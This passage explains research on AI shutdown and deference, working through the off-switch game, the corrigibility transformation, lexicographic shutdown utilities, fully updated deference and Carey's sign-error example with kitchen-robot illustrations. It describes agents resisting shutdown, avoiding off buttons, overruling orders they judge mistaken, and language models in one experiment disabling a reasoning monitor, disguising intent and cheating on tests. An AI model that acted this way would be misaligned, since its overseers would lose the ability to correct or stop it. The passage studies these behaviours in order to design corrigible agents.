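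They show that five numbers determine the robot's best move, whatever the rest of its belief looks like: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the probability that she decides correctly in each case. Write $q^+$ for the probability that she allows a good action and $q^-$ for the probability that she stops a bad one. For the pile, waiting is worth

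$$0.8 \times 10\,q^+ - 0.2 \times 20\,(1-q^-) = 8q^+ - 4(1-q^-)$$

(The theorem as printed has the probability of a correct decision in the last term, where its proof has the probability of a wrong one.)

A robot that expects its plan to be good can accept an owner who rarely intervenes, but it has a reason to avoid one who intervenes too often. Suppose the owner allows every good action but stops only 10% of the bad ones. Waiting is worth 8 - 3.6 = 4.4, so the robot still waits. If she instead stops every bad action but also 60% of the good ones, waiting is worth only 3.2, so the robot acts without her.

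### Mistakes that depend on the stakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a noisily rational human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their paper, a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable person, but the values here use the usual $\beta$, which is the inverse. When $\beta = 0.1$, waiting for the owner's decision about the pile is worth about 5.4, so the robot waits. When $\beta = 0.01$, the owner decides almost at random and waiting is worth 2.4, so the robot throws the pile out at once.

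To get a general formula, the researchers assume that the robot's belief about $U_a$ is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The covariance then equals the variance times the average slope of $\pi$, which gives Theorem 2:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U_a)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

The slope $\pi'$ is how much more likely the human is to allow the action when it is slightly better. If the average slope is negative, she tends to stop better actions more often than worse ones, and the robot should never wait for her decision.

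Setting $\mu = 4$ and $\sigma = 12$ matches the mean and spread of the robot's belief about the pile. With $\beta$ still at 0.1, the formula gives about 2.7 - 1.7 = 1.0, so the robot waits. If the robot is more certain, with $\sigma = 3$, the formula gives about 0.2 - 1.6 = -1.4, so the robot acts. The human is as reliable as before, but the robot has less to learn from her.

If the robot doesn't wait, it acts when $\mu$ is positive and switches itself off when $\mu$ is negative. If $\mu$ is zero, it has nothing to lose by being overruled, so it waits even for a very unreliable human.

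Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether it is driving badly. They write that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler "a big red off switch". An agent that defers only because it expects this to lead to better decisions will sometimes be right not to defer. But it will also refuse to defer to an adult if it wrongly concludes that she is as unreliable as the toddler.

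### Why designers can't just add more doubt

Since uncertainty makes the robot more willing to wait, a designer might want to make it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with a simulated designer who builds a robot for customers with different preferences. Each customer gives the robot a noisy signal of what the action is worth to her. The designer can make the robot treat that signal as less reliable than it is.

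The incentive to wait grew as the robot became more uncertain. But the average value to the customer was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched what the signal justified, and it fell when the designer made the robot more uncertain than that. The loss was greater when the robot had several actions to choose from. A robot that ignores what it knows will often propose the wrong action, and the customer can only accept or reject that proposal.

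### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that an AI may bypass a perfectly rational human even though both want the same thing.

In their main example, a human wants to delete some files, and an AI has code that might do it. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, made for 1.0, or modern code, made for 2.0, and only the AI knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

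| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | -5 |
| 2.0 | -1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human has to decide without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth -1 on average, so she stops the AI. On version 2.0, running the code is worth +2 on average, so she allows it. Their average payoff is 1.

The AI and the human can do better if the AI runs legacy code immediately and waits only when it has modern code. Legacy code gains 3 or loses 1, so running it without asking is worth +1 on average. When the AI waits, the human knows that the code is modern and allows it only on version 2.0. The average rises to 7/4, and Garber and colleagues show that no other plan does as well. The AI bypasses the human on legacy code because a pause is more useful to her if it always means that the code is modern. Both know what she values and are uncertain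 only about the software.

The problem disappears if one side knows everything the other knows, even if neither knows the full situation. Some best plan has the AI always wait if the human knows everything the AI knows, and some best plan has it never wait if it knows everything the human knows. Honest communication can therefore help. If the AI could tell the human which code it has, it could always wait, and she would run the code only when it was compatible, for an average of 2.

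Partial improvements can backfire, however. Another version of the example has three equally likely systems and two types of code, A and B:

| Her system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | -5 |
| 1.1 | -2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI always waits for her decision in the best plan. She allows the code only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the full number, the best plan has the AI run code A without asking and wait only with code B. She then stops code B on version 1.0 and allows it on the other two, so the only outcome they avoid is the -5. The average payoff rises to 4/3, but the AI defers half as often even though the human is better informed.

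Garber and colleagues prove that giving the AI less information can also make it defer less to the human. Letting it send her more messages can have the same effect if it still can't tell her everything. They construct games in which adding one possible message changes the AI from always waiting for her decision to almost never waiting. Some of these effects remain even if she infers nothing about the AI's information from its choice to wait.

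In all these examples, the AI bypasses the human because doing so raises their shared payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that avoiding shutdown for this reason could still do harm, because the payoff function may leave out part of what the human cares about. They don't know how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. Their model also assumes that there is only one round, that the human is rational, and that asking for feedback doesn't lower the payoff. They credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the original results depend on this last assumption.

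### Making the shutdown instruction come first

In the off-switch game, the agent has a reason to accept shutdown only while it expects the human's decision to be useful. Designers may want an agent that shuts down whenever someone tells it to, does its task well the rest of the time, and doesn't try to cause or prevent the instruction.

A theorem by Elliott Thornley (2024) explains why it is hard to design an agent that lets humans switch it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) presents the theorem using an agent that can press its shutdown button, prevent anyone from pressing it, or leave it alone, and that cares only about what happens as a result. The agent prevents the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and presses it if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed.

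Benavoli and colleagues treat shutdown as a special kind of assistance game. Each option specifies whether the robot shuts down and what it does about its task. The human instructs the robot to shut down or stay on. They want the robot never to block a shutdown she has ordered or cause one she hasn't. They assume that her preferences about the task and about shutdown are independent, so the total utility is the sum of a utility for the task and a utility for shutdown.

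Giving shutdown a fixed value can't ensure that a robot both shuts down when told to stop and stays on when told to keep working. If shutting down has a higher value than staying on, the robot may shut down even when told to keep working, and if it has a lower value, the robot may keep going when told to stop. The value has to depend on the instruction, so that the robot gets a bonus for doing what the human asked.

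The bonus for obeying a shutdown order must also be larger than anything the robot could gain from its task. Suppose the bonus is 50 and the robot can clear piles of paper worth 10 each. With four piles left, it obeys the order. With six left, it gains more by ignoring the order. No finite bonus is large enough for every possible list of tasks. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 10 and infinity plus 20 are the same, so the robot could no longer tell good work from bad.

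Benavoli and colleagues give the robot a lexicographic utility. The robot first compares options by whether they follow the shutdown instruction and considers task value only to break ties, so no amount of useful work can outweigh an order to stop. Uncertainty about the human's preferences still gives the robot a reason to defer, but only in decisions about the task.

This robot obeys for a different reason from the robot in the off-switch game. It would shut down even if it were certain that the human was wrong, so the self-driving car would also stop if the toddler told it to. Benavoli and colleagues say that the surroundings must be able to cope with a shutdown, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot. They also assume that people make no mistakes in the instruction itself. Their model leaves out time, and they acknowledge Thornley's observation that an agent might accept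 a loss now so that it can manipulate the button later. They have not yet worked out how to build the lexicographic system.

### When the agent can find out another way

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U_a$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues end the original paper by cautioning that a robot with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of another source as a third condition for deference, in addition to the agent's uncertainty being well-founded and the human's decisions being informative.

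Suppose the owner keeps a diary, and an entry about the papers correctly shows what she wants 90% of the time. A robot that follows the diary expects 12 × 0.9 - 4 = 6.8. If she makes mistakes 20% of the time, leaving the decision to her is worth 12 × 0.8 - 4 = 5.6. The robot therefore does better by following the diary and keeping her away from the switch.

If she errs only 10% of the time, she is as reliable as the diary, but the robot can use both. When the diary suggests that she is keeping the papers, the robot still lets her decide, because her error rate is below the 18% limit for doing so. When the diary suggests that she wants them gone, the limit falls to 5%, so the robot throws them out without waiting for her, though it would have waited if it had never found the diary.

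## Could a fixed-reward agent be made to do the same things?

A reward-learning agent also has a fixed objective, because it always tries to maximise the owner's reward, whatever that turns out to be. It is therefore mostly correct to say that the two kinds of agent are not really different, and that a fixed-reward agent would also ask, watch and wait if its designers chose the right reward function.

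### One decision-maker instead of two

Theorem 1 of the assistance-game paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduces the game to a POMDP by replacing the two players with a single decision-maker, called the coordinator. The coordinator sees everything that both players see, but not $\theta$. At each step it gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule for what to do under each possible $\theta$. The human knows $\theta$, so she can follow the rule, and the coordinator updates its belief about $\theta$ from what she does. For every pair of policies in the game, some policy in the POMDP earns the same total reward.

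Suppose the kitchen owner can either put a sheet of paper back on the pile or bin it. With two possible values of $\theta$, there are four rules: always put it back, always bin it, bin it only if she wants the papers gone, and bin it only if she is keeping them. The coordinator learns nothing about $\theta$ from her action under the first two rules, but learns its exact value under the other two.

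The hidden state of this POMDP is the world state together with $\theta$, so a kitchen with 1,000 possible arrangements and two possible values of $\theta$ has only 2,000 hidden states. In a more general cooperative game, each player may have seen things that the other hasn't, and the hidden state would have to include both histories. Here the human's only private knowledge is $\theta$, so the robot's belief about $\theta$ can replace the whole history (Corollary 1). The problem can still be hard because the number of rules grows quickly. With ten values of $\theta$ and five actions for the human, the coordinator has $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million, rules to choose from at every step.

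The POMDP has one reward function, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which the designers write down once. For the pile, it gives +10 or -20 depending on a hidden fact. A general-purpose POMDP planner with this reward function needs no special code for preferences. It will ask the owner about the papers for the same reason that it would open a cupboard to look for a glass. A fixed-reward agent can run the same planner with +4 in place of both values. The two agents therefore reason in the same way, but they differ in whether the reward depends on something hidden and whether the agent's model connects that hidden thing to what people do.

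### A reward that depends on her answer

A designer can even remove the hidden fact. Suppose the robot has this fixed reward for throwing the pile out:

- +4 if the owner has said nothing about it
- +10 if she has said that she wants it gone
- -20 if she has said that she is keeping it

The robot is certain of this reward function, and her answer only determines which line of it applies. If the robot expects a yes 80% of the time, asking her is worth 8 before subtracting the penalty for asking, the same as for the uncertain robot.

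Each line gives the expected true reward, given what the robot has heard. For any history $h$, the general formula is

$$\bar{R}(h) = \mathbb{E}[R_\theta(h) \mid h]$$

Vanessa Kosoy's essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* shows that this replacement does not change any policy's expected reward. The mean-reward theorem is the special case in which no history contains evidence about $\theta$.

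A fixed-reward agent can do the same things, provided that its reward function takes the owner's answers into account. But to write that function, the designer must make, for each possible history, the inference that a reward-learning agent would make for itself while acting. Twenty yes-or-no observations already allow more than a million histories. Kosoy also warns that the new reward function is more complicated, so an algorithm that doesn't exploit the problem's special form may take much longer to solve it. And because the replacement doesn't preserve regret, it doesn't show how much the agent would gain from a new source of information.

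Reward functions over histories are also so flexible that it means little to say a fixed-reward agent could be made to do the same things. Kosoy points out that one can easily construct such a function to make any given policy optimal. For example, the designer could give the agent a reward of 1 whenever it does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. A fixed-reward agent can therefore be made to do anything, including ask questions. It matters more whether the agent stops asking when the answers stop being useful.

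### When the signal is the reward

Ordinary reinforcement learners also learn from a signal, but for them the signal is the reward itself. Suppose a robot's owner says "good" or "bad" as she watches it work. One robot's task is to hear "good" as often as possible, while another's is to do what she wants, using "good" as evidence of what that is. The two may behave alike while she comments on everything. If she goes out for an hour, the first robot has nothing to gain from clearing the kitchen, because nobody will say "good". The second robot still has the same task and can use what it has learned about what she wants.

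*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses a formal model of the second case. The environment generates a reward at every step, but a separate monitor may hide it from the agent. If the monitor is a human supervisor and she leaves, the agent stops seeing rewards, but its task stays the same, because she would still give the same rewards if she were there. Some rewards may stay hidden however long the agent explores. After enough exploration, the paper's agent assumes that those rewards are as low as possible.

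A common method of exploration, called optimism, can fail when rewards are hidden. An optimistic agent assumes that anything it hasn't tried is excellent until experience shows otherwise. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example with a small coin nearby and a large coin further away. Every step carries a penalty, and the agent can see what a coin is worth only after pressing a button. An optimistic agent assumes both coins are equally valuable, so it takes the small one, which is closer, without pressing the button. It never sees the coin's value, so it never corrects that assumption. To find the best policy, it first has to press the button, which earns no reward in itself.

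In *active reinforcement learning*, the agent pays a fixed cost each time it sees a reward. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) identifies the long-term value of reward information as the central question. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two machines, and seeing a payment costs 1. The first machine always pays 0.6. The second pays the same amount every round, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the agent never looks, it should use the first machine and earn 0.6 per round. If it tries the second machine once and looks, it earns on average 1.1 less in that round than the first machine would have given it. Afterwards it can use the better machine and earn 0.8 per round on average. Looking is therefore worthwhile if at least seven rounds remain, including the one in which it looks. In more complex problems, the agent has to compare many possible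 sequences of looking and acting. Krueger and colleagues write that the exact calculation is intractable even for problems with only a few machines and no changing state, so they test approximate rules.

The agent should also observe rewards only where knowing them could change what it does. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) illustrates this with two small maps. In one, the agent walks down a corridor to a fork. It can't avoid the corridor, so it should accept the penalty for seeing rewards only at the fork. In the other, the fork comes first and each branch continues for several steps, so the rewards along both branches affect the first choice and may all be worth seeing.

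These agents seek information about their reward without any theory of human preferences, because a query shows them the reward. An ordinary reinforcement learner never has to decide whether to query, since it sees the reward after every action.

Some rewards are harder to observe than that. Kosoy imagines a machine that makes paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to see how many there are, but this makes the equipment inside move and ruin the paperclips. The machine therefore has to keep the shutter closed most of the time and rely on what it learned from occasional looks. Its goal is to have paperclips, and seeing them matters only as evidence of how many it has.

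### Paying an agent to ask

Designers could give a fixed-reward agent a bonus for the behaviour they want, instead of writing a reward for every possible history. Suppose throwing the pile out is worth +4, each question earns a bonus of 2, and interrupting the owner subtracts 1. The robot then gains 1 from every question, so it keeps asking whether she wants the papers gone after she has answered, and it would ask just as readily if she were asleep. If the bonus is only 0.5, the robot loses 0.5 from every question and never asks, even when throwing out the wrong papers would be worth −3,980 to her.

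The value of an answer depends on the stakes and on what the robot already knows, so no single bonus works for every question. A bonus equal to the value of the answer would work, but to calculate it, the designer needs the candidate reward functions and their probabilities, which are what a reward-learning agent uses.

Bonuses for accepting shutdown have a similar problem. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes an agent that must cross a tile to reach a target. The tile sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables it. An agent rewarded only for reaching the target refuses the request. If the designers forbid refusal, it first detours to press the button. If they reward it for accepting shutdown, it goes back over the tile to trigger more requests.

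In another of Hudson's tests, an agent earned reward for picking either ripe or unripe fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that would make it pick only ripe fruit. When the agent received a large bonus for being updated, it often ignored a ripe fruit beside it and went looking for unripe fruit to pick under supervision.

### Rewarding readiness to be corrected

Hudson's solution rewards the agent for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one arrives. An agent is corrigible if it doesn't resist correction or shutdown. Hudson's method aims to make agents with nearly any goal corrigible, including goals unrelated to human preferences.

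The designers first give the agent a free way to refuse updates, so each action now includes a choice between accepting and refusing. They then calculate what the action would earn under the original goal if the agent refused all updates at that step. The agent receives this amount whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus $\delta$ if it accepts:

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}(i = 1)$$

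Here $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the same basic action, with updates refused in $a_0$ and accepted in $a_1$, and $Q_G$ is the predicted long-term reward under the original goal. The agent maximises only the reward for its current choice, which it receives after choosing an action but before carrying it out.

As an illustration, suppose reaching the target is worth 10, the detour to the button costs 1, and the tile triggers a request half the time. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are:

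| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now goes straight to the target and accepts any request on the way. It gains nothing by causing or preventing one, because its reward doesn't depend on whether a request arrives.

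The method requires every other way of blocking updates to leave the agent worse off, because otherwise the agent has no reason to avoid them. The designers must also specify which channels count for sending updates. Hudson's guarantee of equal performance further assumes that the same action has the same consequences whichever goal the agent has. That assumption would fail if people treated corrigible agents differently, though Hudson expects people to cooperate with them more. An extension covers new agents that the agent creates, but requires a known list of the actions that would create incorrigible ones.

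Hudson tested the idea on language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had coding tasks they could pass only by exploiting the tests. They were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found intent to cheat. When Hudson told the models that their goal was to pass the tests and that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4% of the time, averaged over three models. With the transformed goal, they did so 1.0% of the time. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%.

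The models with the transformed goal still cheated in 92.2% of cases, as the experiment intended, since their original goal was to pass the tests. They accepted being stopped, but unlike an agent learning what someone wants, they didn't treat the prospect of shutdown as evidence that cheating was wrong. An agent with a transformed goal also obeys bad instructions if they come through the right channel, and it may do a lot of damage before anyone sends a good one.

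### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, rewards deference directly in a version of the off-switch game where the agent can also send messages. The agent has five reward functions, in order of importance:

1. It earns +1 for waiting for the human's decision and -1 for acting without her or switching itself off.
2. It loses reward if it changes the chance that the off switch works.
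3. It earns +1 if everything it says is true and -1 otherwise.
4. It loses reward if it changes what it could achieve on a set of other goals.
5. It earns the ordinary reward for the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum, with weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ large enough to stop a lower item from outweighing a higher one. If the task reward always lies between $-B$ and $B$, the weight on waiting must satisfy

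$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$$

Suppose $B$ is 20 and the weights on truthfulness, caution and the task are 101, 100 and 1. The weight on waiting must then exceed 171. An agent that acts without waiting loses more than 342 on waiting and can gain at most 202 + 100 + 40 = 342 on truthfulness, caution and the task. Finite weights are enough because the task reward has a limit, unlike in Benavoli and colleagues' setting, where the piles of paper could keep adding reward.

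Nayebi's agent therefore always waits, regardless of what it believes about the papers or how poor the owner's judgement is, even if she decides by flipping a coin. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example, always waiting does worse than sometimes bypassing the human, unless the agent tells her which code it has. The truthfulness reward gives the agent no reason to tell her, because an agent that stays silent never says anything false, so the reason has to come from the task reward.

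Nayebi proves that being corrigible and being beneficial are independent properties of an agent. His proof that this particular agent does no harm on average also assumes that the human stops it whenever, given what she knows, she expects its action to be worse than shutting it down, and that shutting it down is not harmful on average. The agent therefore relies mostly on the human to judge what is good for her.

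As stated, the theorem for tasks with many steps doesn't cover agents that plan far ahead. It requires each of three safety margins to be larger than $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $B_{\max} = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$. One of these margins is always smaller than $\alpha_4$, and $B_{\max}$ is more than four times $\alpha_4$ because $\alpha_4$ is the smallest of the first four weights. The condition can therefore hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9, which means that a reward two steps away counts for less than 1.3% of an immediate one. Larger weights don't help, because $B_{\max}$ grows with them.

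### Replacing the evidence with noise

An agent that asks in order to learn can be hard to distinguish from one that is rewarded for asking when the person's answers are useful. One way to tell them apart is to replace the answers with noise. In the kitchen example, the owner would say yes 80% of the time regardless of what she wants. A reward-learning robot should then stop asking, because throwing the pile out is worth +4 after either answer, but a robot that gets a bonus for each question keeps asking.

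The robot has to know, or be able to work out, that her answers are noise. If it still believes she is truthful, it will keep asking, and the test will show only that its model of her is wrong.

The same test works for the other behaviours. If the owner's movements have nothing to do with her preferences, watching them leaves the probability of "keep" at 0.2. If she lets the robot go ahead 80% of the time at random, waiting for her decision is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, less than the 4 it expects from acting at once, so it acts without her. If she orders it to switch off at random, the order doesn't change its belief. It still expects +4 from throwing the pile out, so it will resist if it can do so with little effort. Nayebi's agent still waits for her decision, and Hudson's still accepts the order. These two agents are therefore safer than the robot when it wrongly dismisses the owner's decisions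 as noise, but less useful when it is right.

Keeping options open is harder to classify. In the delayed specification game, how long the robot should leave the pile alone depends on how soon it expects to hear from the owner. Suppose that each evening, starting tomorrow, the owner has a chance $p$ of telling the robot what she wants, and that rewards lose 5% of their value for each evening of delay. If $p$ is 50%, leaving the pile until she speaks is worth about 7.2. If $p$ is 2%, it is worth 2.2, so the robot throws the pile out tonight. Waiting and throwing the pile out tonight are equally good when $p$ is about 5%.

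*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* proves that a fixed reward function can produce the same behaviour until the message arrives. If the chance of a message is $p$ at every step, an ordinary agent can use

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar{R}(s) + p\,\mathbb{E}_R[V^*_R(s)]$$

with a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. The first part is the mean reward. The second part measures how well the agent could do from state $s$, on average, once it knew the true reward. As $p$ approaches zero, the second part disappears and the agent maximises the mean reward. It would also have no reason to wait for a message that it knew to be noise.

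An agent may keep its options open for reasons unrelated to learning its reward. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves that in a range of environments, most reward functions have optimal policies that keep options open, often by avoiding shutdown. An agent that is sure of its goal may therefore protect its battery, its access to the kitchen and its ability to keep running, which can conflict with accepting shutdown.

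Turner also developed attainable utility preservation, a method that penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals. He found that it made agents cautious even when he chose those goals at random, without using any information about what the designer wanted. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* tested the method with 20 random goals in two small grid worlds. The agent pursued its original goal for ten steps, and the researchers then scored how well it could do under a different reward function.

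In the first world, an agent could reach its goal quickly by pushing a box into a corner, where it would be stuck for good. The cautious agent scored higher than an ordinary one on 78% of 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions. In the second world, the agent risked bumping into a person walking back and forth, and the cautious agent scored higher on only 49%. The researchers don't know why the results differed. In both worlds, the cautious agent did far better than the ordinary one when the true reward function penalised the side effect, and only slightly worse when the function rewarded it.

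The table applies the noise test to the pile, leaving out the costs of asking and delay.

| Behaviour | If the signal is informative | If the signal is noise | A fixed-reward agent that does it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | Worth 8, against 4 for acting now, so the robot asks | Worth 4, so it doesn't ask | One that earns a bonus for each question |
| Watching | "Keep" rises from 0.2 to 0.45 if she leaves the pile alone | "Keep" stays at 0.2, so it has no reason to watch | One that needs to predict where she will walk |
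| Waiting for approval | Worth 8, against 4 for acting now, so it waits | Worth 3.2, so it acts | Nayebi's agent |
| Accepting switch-off | After the order, throwing the pile out is worth -20, so it accepts | Throwing the pile out is still worth +4, so it resists if it can | Hudson's agent |
| Keeping options open | Leaving the pile until tomorrow is worth 8, so it waits | Leaving it is worth at most 4, so it has no reason to wait | Turner's cautious agent, or one that needs the options for its own goal |

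## Does deference last once the agent has learned a lot?

A robot may stop waiting for its owner's decisions once it has learned enough about what she wants from her diary or her past decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a robot that faces the off switch only once, and left repeated decisions and mistaken models to later work.

Suppose a similar pile of papers appears on the kitchen table every week. The owner either wants every pile gone or is keeping something in every pile. The rewards are still +10 and -20, and the robot still starts with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Each week she has an independent one-in-ten chance of making the wrong decision. In the first week, waiting for her is worth 6.8 and acting alone is worth 4, so the robot waits.

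If she lets the robot go ahead, the probability that she wants the papers gone rises to 0.72 / 0.74, or about 0.973. In the second week, acting alone is worth 9.19 and waiting is worth 8.70, so the robot no longer waits.

| Her decisions so far | Probability she wants them gone | Acting alone | Letting her decide | What the robot does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | +4.0 | +6.8 | waits for her |
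| One approval | 0.97 | +9.2 | +8.7 | throws the pile out |
| One veto | 0.31 | -10.8 | +1.4 | waits for her |
| Two vetoes | 0.05 | -18.6 | -1.5 | leaves the pile alone |

After one approval, a veto would cancel it out and return the probability to 0.8, where throwing the pile out is still worth +4. The robot would do better to overrule that veto, so it gains nothing by giving her the chance to make it. This holds for any error rate above zero. It also holds when the robot is unsure of her error rate, as long as she is equally likely to err in either direction.

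This robot considers only the current week's reward. A robot that planned ahead would wait longer, because her decision this week would also help it with later piles. However, each approval would leave it less to learn.

Once the robot acts alone, it no longer sees the owner's decisions, so if she wanted to keep her papers but approved throwing them out by mistake, it throws them out every week from then on. This happens to about 11% of the owners who want to keep their papers. Averaged over all owners, though, the robot earns about 7.5 a week, compared with 6.8 for a robot that always waits.

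### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls the general problem "fully updated deference". The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that makes office supplies. The AI thinks it equally likely that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer lunges for the off switch.

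The AI now has two plausible theories left about its reward. If it picks one or divides its effort between them, it expects to achieve about half of what is possible. The programmer knows which theory is right, so accepting shutdown is better if people would achieve more than half without the AI. With a million theories left, guessing would be nearly worthless, so accepting shutdown would be better even if people would achieve very little without the AI. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group at Berkeley, makes this case for deference.

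Yudkowsky objects that the AI could instead refuse to be switched off, keep learning until it knows which theory is right, and then make the right supplies itself. If it is more capable than people, this is worth more to it than shutdown. An AI that expects to learn the answer later therefore has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain. Its three theories may also all be wrong, because people may not want a universe full of office supplies, even in their favourite colour.

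Designers can't avoid the problem by giving the AI doubts it can never resolve, because it would then act on the average of its candidate reward functions.

In replies printed by Astral Codex Ten, Russell argued that refusing shutdown in order to keep observing is itself an action that may do harm, for example by using scarce resources or blocking train tracks, so the AI would have a reason to let people decide about that too. He also argued that an AI can become certain of a terrible objective only if its prior gave every better one zero probability. He added that if the prior excludes the true objective but includes one that would give people 99.9% of the value, people would probably still do far better than on their own.

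The LessWrong discussion *Is CIRL a promising agenda?* includes a similar reply, that an AI which does good things need not defer forever. The weekly piles example supports this, since the robot that stops waiting serves its owners better on average when its prior and its estimate of their error rate are correct, as they are there.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI can stop learning before it is certain. It stops when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, and then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. He expects that average to be far from what people value under any learning rule that anyone can now state. Russell's 99.9% refers to the value people would receive, and that value could be tiny even if the learned reward function were right about almost everything.

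Astral Codex Ten leaves the dispute open but identifies its crux as whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

### A reward function with one wrong sign

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a small example of such a model. A robot chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The value of the risky action depends on a parameter $\theta$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Only the human knows $\theta$, and she recommends an action before the robot moves. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error in the robot's reward function.

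| | $\theta = 0$ | $\theta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | -50 |
| Risky action, as the faulty robot calculates it | 2 | 54 |

The faulty robot is uncertain about $\theta$ and is trying to maximise the human's reward. But it prefers the risky action for either value of $\theta$, so nothing the human can tell it about $\theta$ will change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, she loses 50, which lowers her average reward by 2.5. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, her average reward is -1.05.

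Carey then adds a shutdown button that the human can press after the robot has chosen the risky action but before that action does any harm. The robot can decide whether to obey. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty robot expects carrying on to be worth 2 or 54. It assumes that the human gives a random order less than 1% of the time and otherwise gives the best one. Because shutdown is never best according to its reward function, the robot treats the order as random and carries on.

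If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey the button, the human can always recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot does anything else. A working robot then earns her 1 and a faulty one 0, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot takes a route that avoids the button if there is one.

Carey considers two ways to prevent this. The first is to give the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then even a working robot shuts down and achieves nothing. The second is to compensate the robot for the reward it would have earned by carrying on. This works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly increases that reward, for instance because the robot can use the button's parts for something else.

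None of this contradicts the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct. But people need a shutdown button most when other parts of the system have failed, so Carey argues that the button should not depend on an error-free prior and reward function. He recommends a small, separate module that is simple enough to verify and can override everything else. The robot must also have no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible within the assistance-game framework but doesn't provide one.

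### Orders that the robot's model can't explain

Sign errors are only one way for a model to be wrong. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot whose model leaves something out. At each step $n$, the human gives an order $o_n$ and the robot decides whether to follow it. The *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward that the robot earns, on average, compared with simply obeying:

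$$\Delta_n = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_n, \pi_R(h)) - R(s_n, o_n)\right]$$

Here $s_n$ is the state and $\pi_R(h)$ is the action the robot chooses given the history $h$ of states and orders. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero.

If the robot's model is correct and it acts on the average of its beliefs, its advantage to the human over a robot that always obeys is never negative. Such a robot always obeys only if the human never makes mistakes. Otherwise, it obeys less as it learns to follow only the orders that are best for her. The less reliable she is, the more the robot can eventually gain by departing from her orders, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

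In the simulations, the human usually cared about ten features of each action. Robots whose models left out some of these features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still ended up with the full advantage over always obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

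An order can look like a mistake to a robot that doesn't account for something its owner cares about. Suppose the kitchen robot can save one of three envelopes, which are one, two and three years old. The owner tells it to save the two-year-old one, which contains a photograph. The robot knows nothing about photographs and assumes that an envelope's value rises or falls steadily with age. Under that assumption, the best choice must be either the newest or the oldest envelope, so the robot disregards her order.

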